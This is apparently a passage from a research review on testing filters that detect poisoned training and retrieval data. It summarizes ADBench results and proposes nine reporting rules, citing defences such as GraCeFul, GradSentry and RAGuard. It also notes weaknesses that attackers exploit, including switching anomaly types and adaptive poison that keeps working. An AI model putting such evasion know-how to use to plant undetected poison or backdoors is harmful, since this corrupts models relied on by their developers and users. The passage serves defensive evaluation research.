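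*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether any general-purpose anomaly detector is better than the rest, using 30 algorithms and 57 datasets in 98,436 experiments. None of the 14 unsupervised algorithms, which had no labelled examples of anomalies, was statistically better than the other 13.

When Han and colleagues labelled just 1% of the anomalies, most of the algorithms designed to use partial labels beat the best unsupervised one. In a dataset with 500 poisoned records, that would be five confirmed examples. They also created anomalies of specific types, such as tight clusters or records far from all the others. For each type, the best unsupervised algorithm beat even the algorithms that had labels. Knowing the type of anomaly to look for can therefore help more than having labelled examples, but an attacker can switch to a different type.

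Many of ADBench's datasets come from areas such as medical diagnosis and fraud detection, but the benchmark doesn't test detection of poisoned data. To make anomalies from text or images, ADBench treats one category as normal and adds a small number of records from the others. A sports story among business news is much easier to define as an anomaly than a false sentence in an otherwise ordinary article.

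*Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) follows ADBench's protocol but trains every method on data without anomalies. This removes masking, so its scores don't show how the methods would perform on a dataset that is already poisoned.

### What a test should report

Of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 don't report a false-positive rate at the threshold the filter actually uses. They propose six reporting rules for retrieval filters. A minimum for filters of both training and retrieval data would include:

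1. **Recall and false-positive rate at the threshold in use.** Kumar and Sahaym's filter had an AUROC of 0.953 while missing 98.6% of the poison.
2. **A clean-only test.** GraCeFul removed no clean records from the poisoned WebQA data but nearly half of the unpoisoned version.
3. **What the defender has to know.** This includes the poison rate, any clean reference data and how the researchers chose the threshold. GradSentry's F1 with one layer was either 18% or 95%, depending on the threshold.
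4. **Several poison rates, with the number of poisoned records left at each.** GraCeFul looked excellent at 10% poison and failed when most of the data was poisoned.
5. **Attack success without a filter, with the filter, and in an untampered model.** Phantom never succeeded in one benchmark even without a defence, and untampered Mistral complied with 83% of harmful requests.
6. **A very simple rule for comparison, and poison that the filter should be able to catch.** Checking for a copied question worked better than RAGuard. Without an easy case, a badly configured filter looks the same as a poor method.
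7. **Attacks that the designers didn't use to build the filter, and at least one adaptive attack.** GradSentry's tests all used the same malicious ending. For adaptive attacks, researchers also need to check that the altered poison still works.
8. **Accuracy over several training runs, and the kinds of clean records removed.** One model lost about eight points after perfect filtering, and an average can hide the loss of rare records.
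9. **Computing time at more than one dataset size.** A method that takes three minutes on 3,401 records may be impractical on a million.
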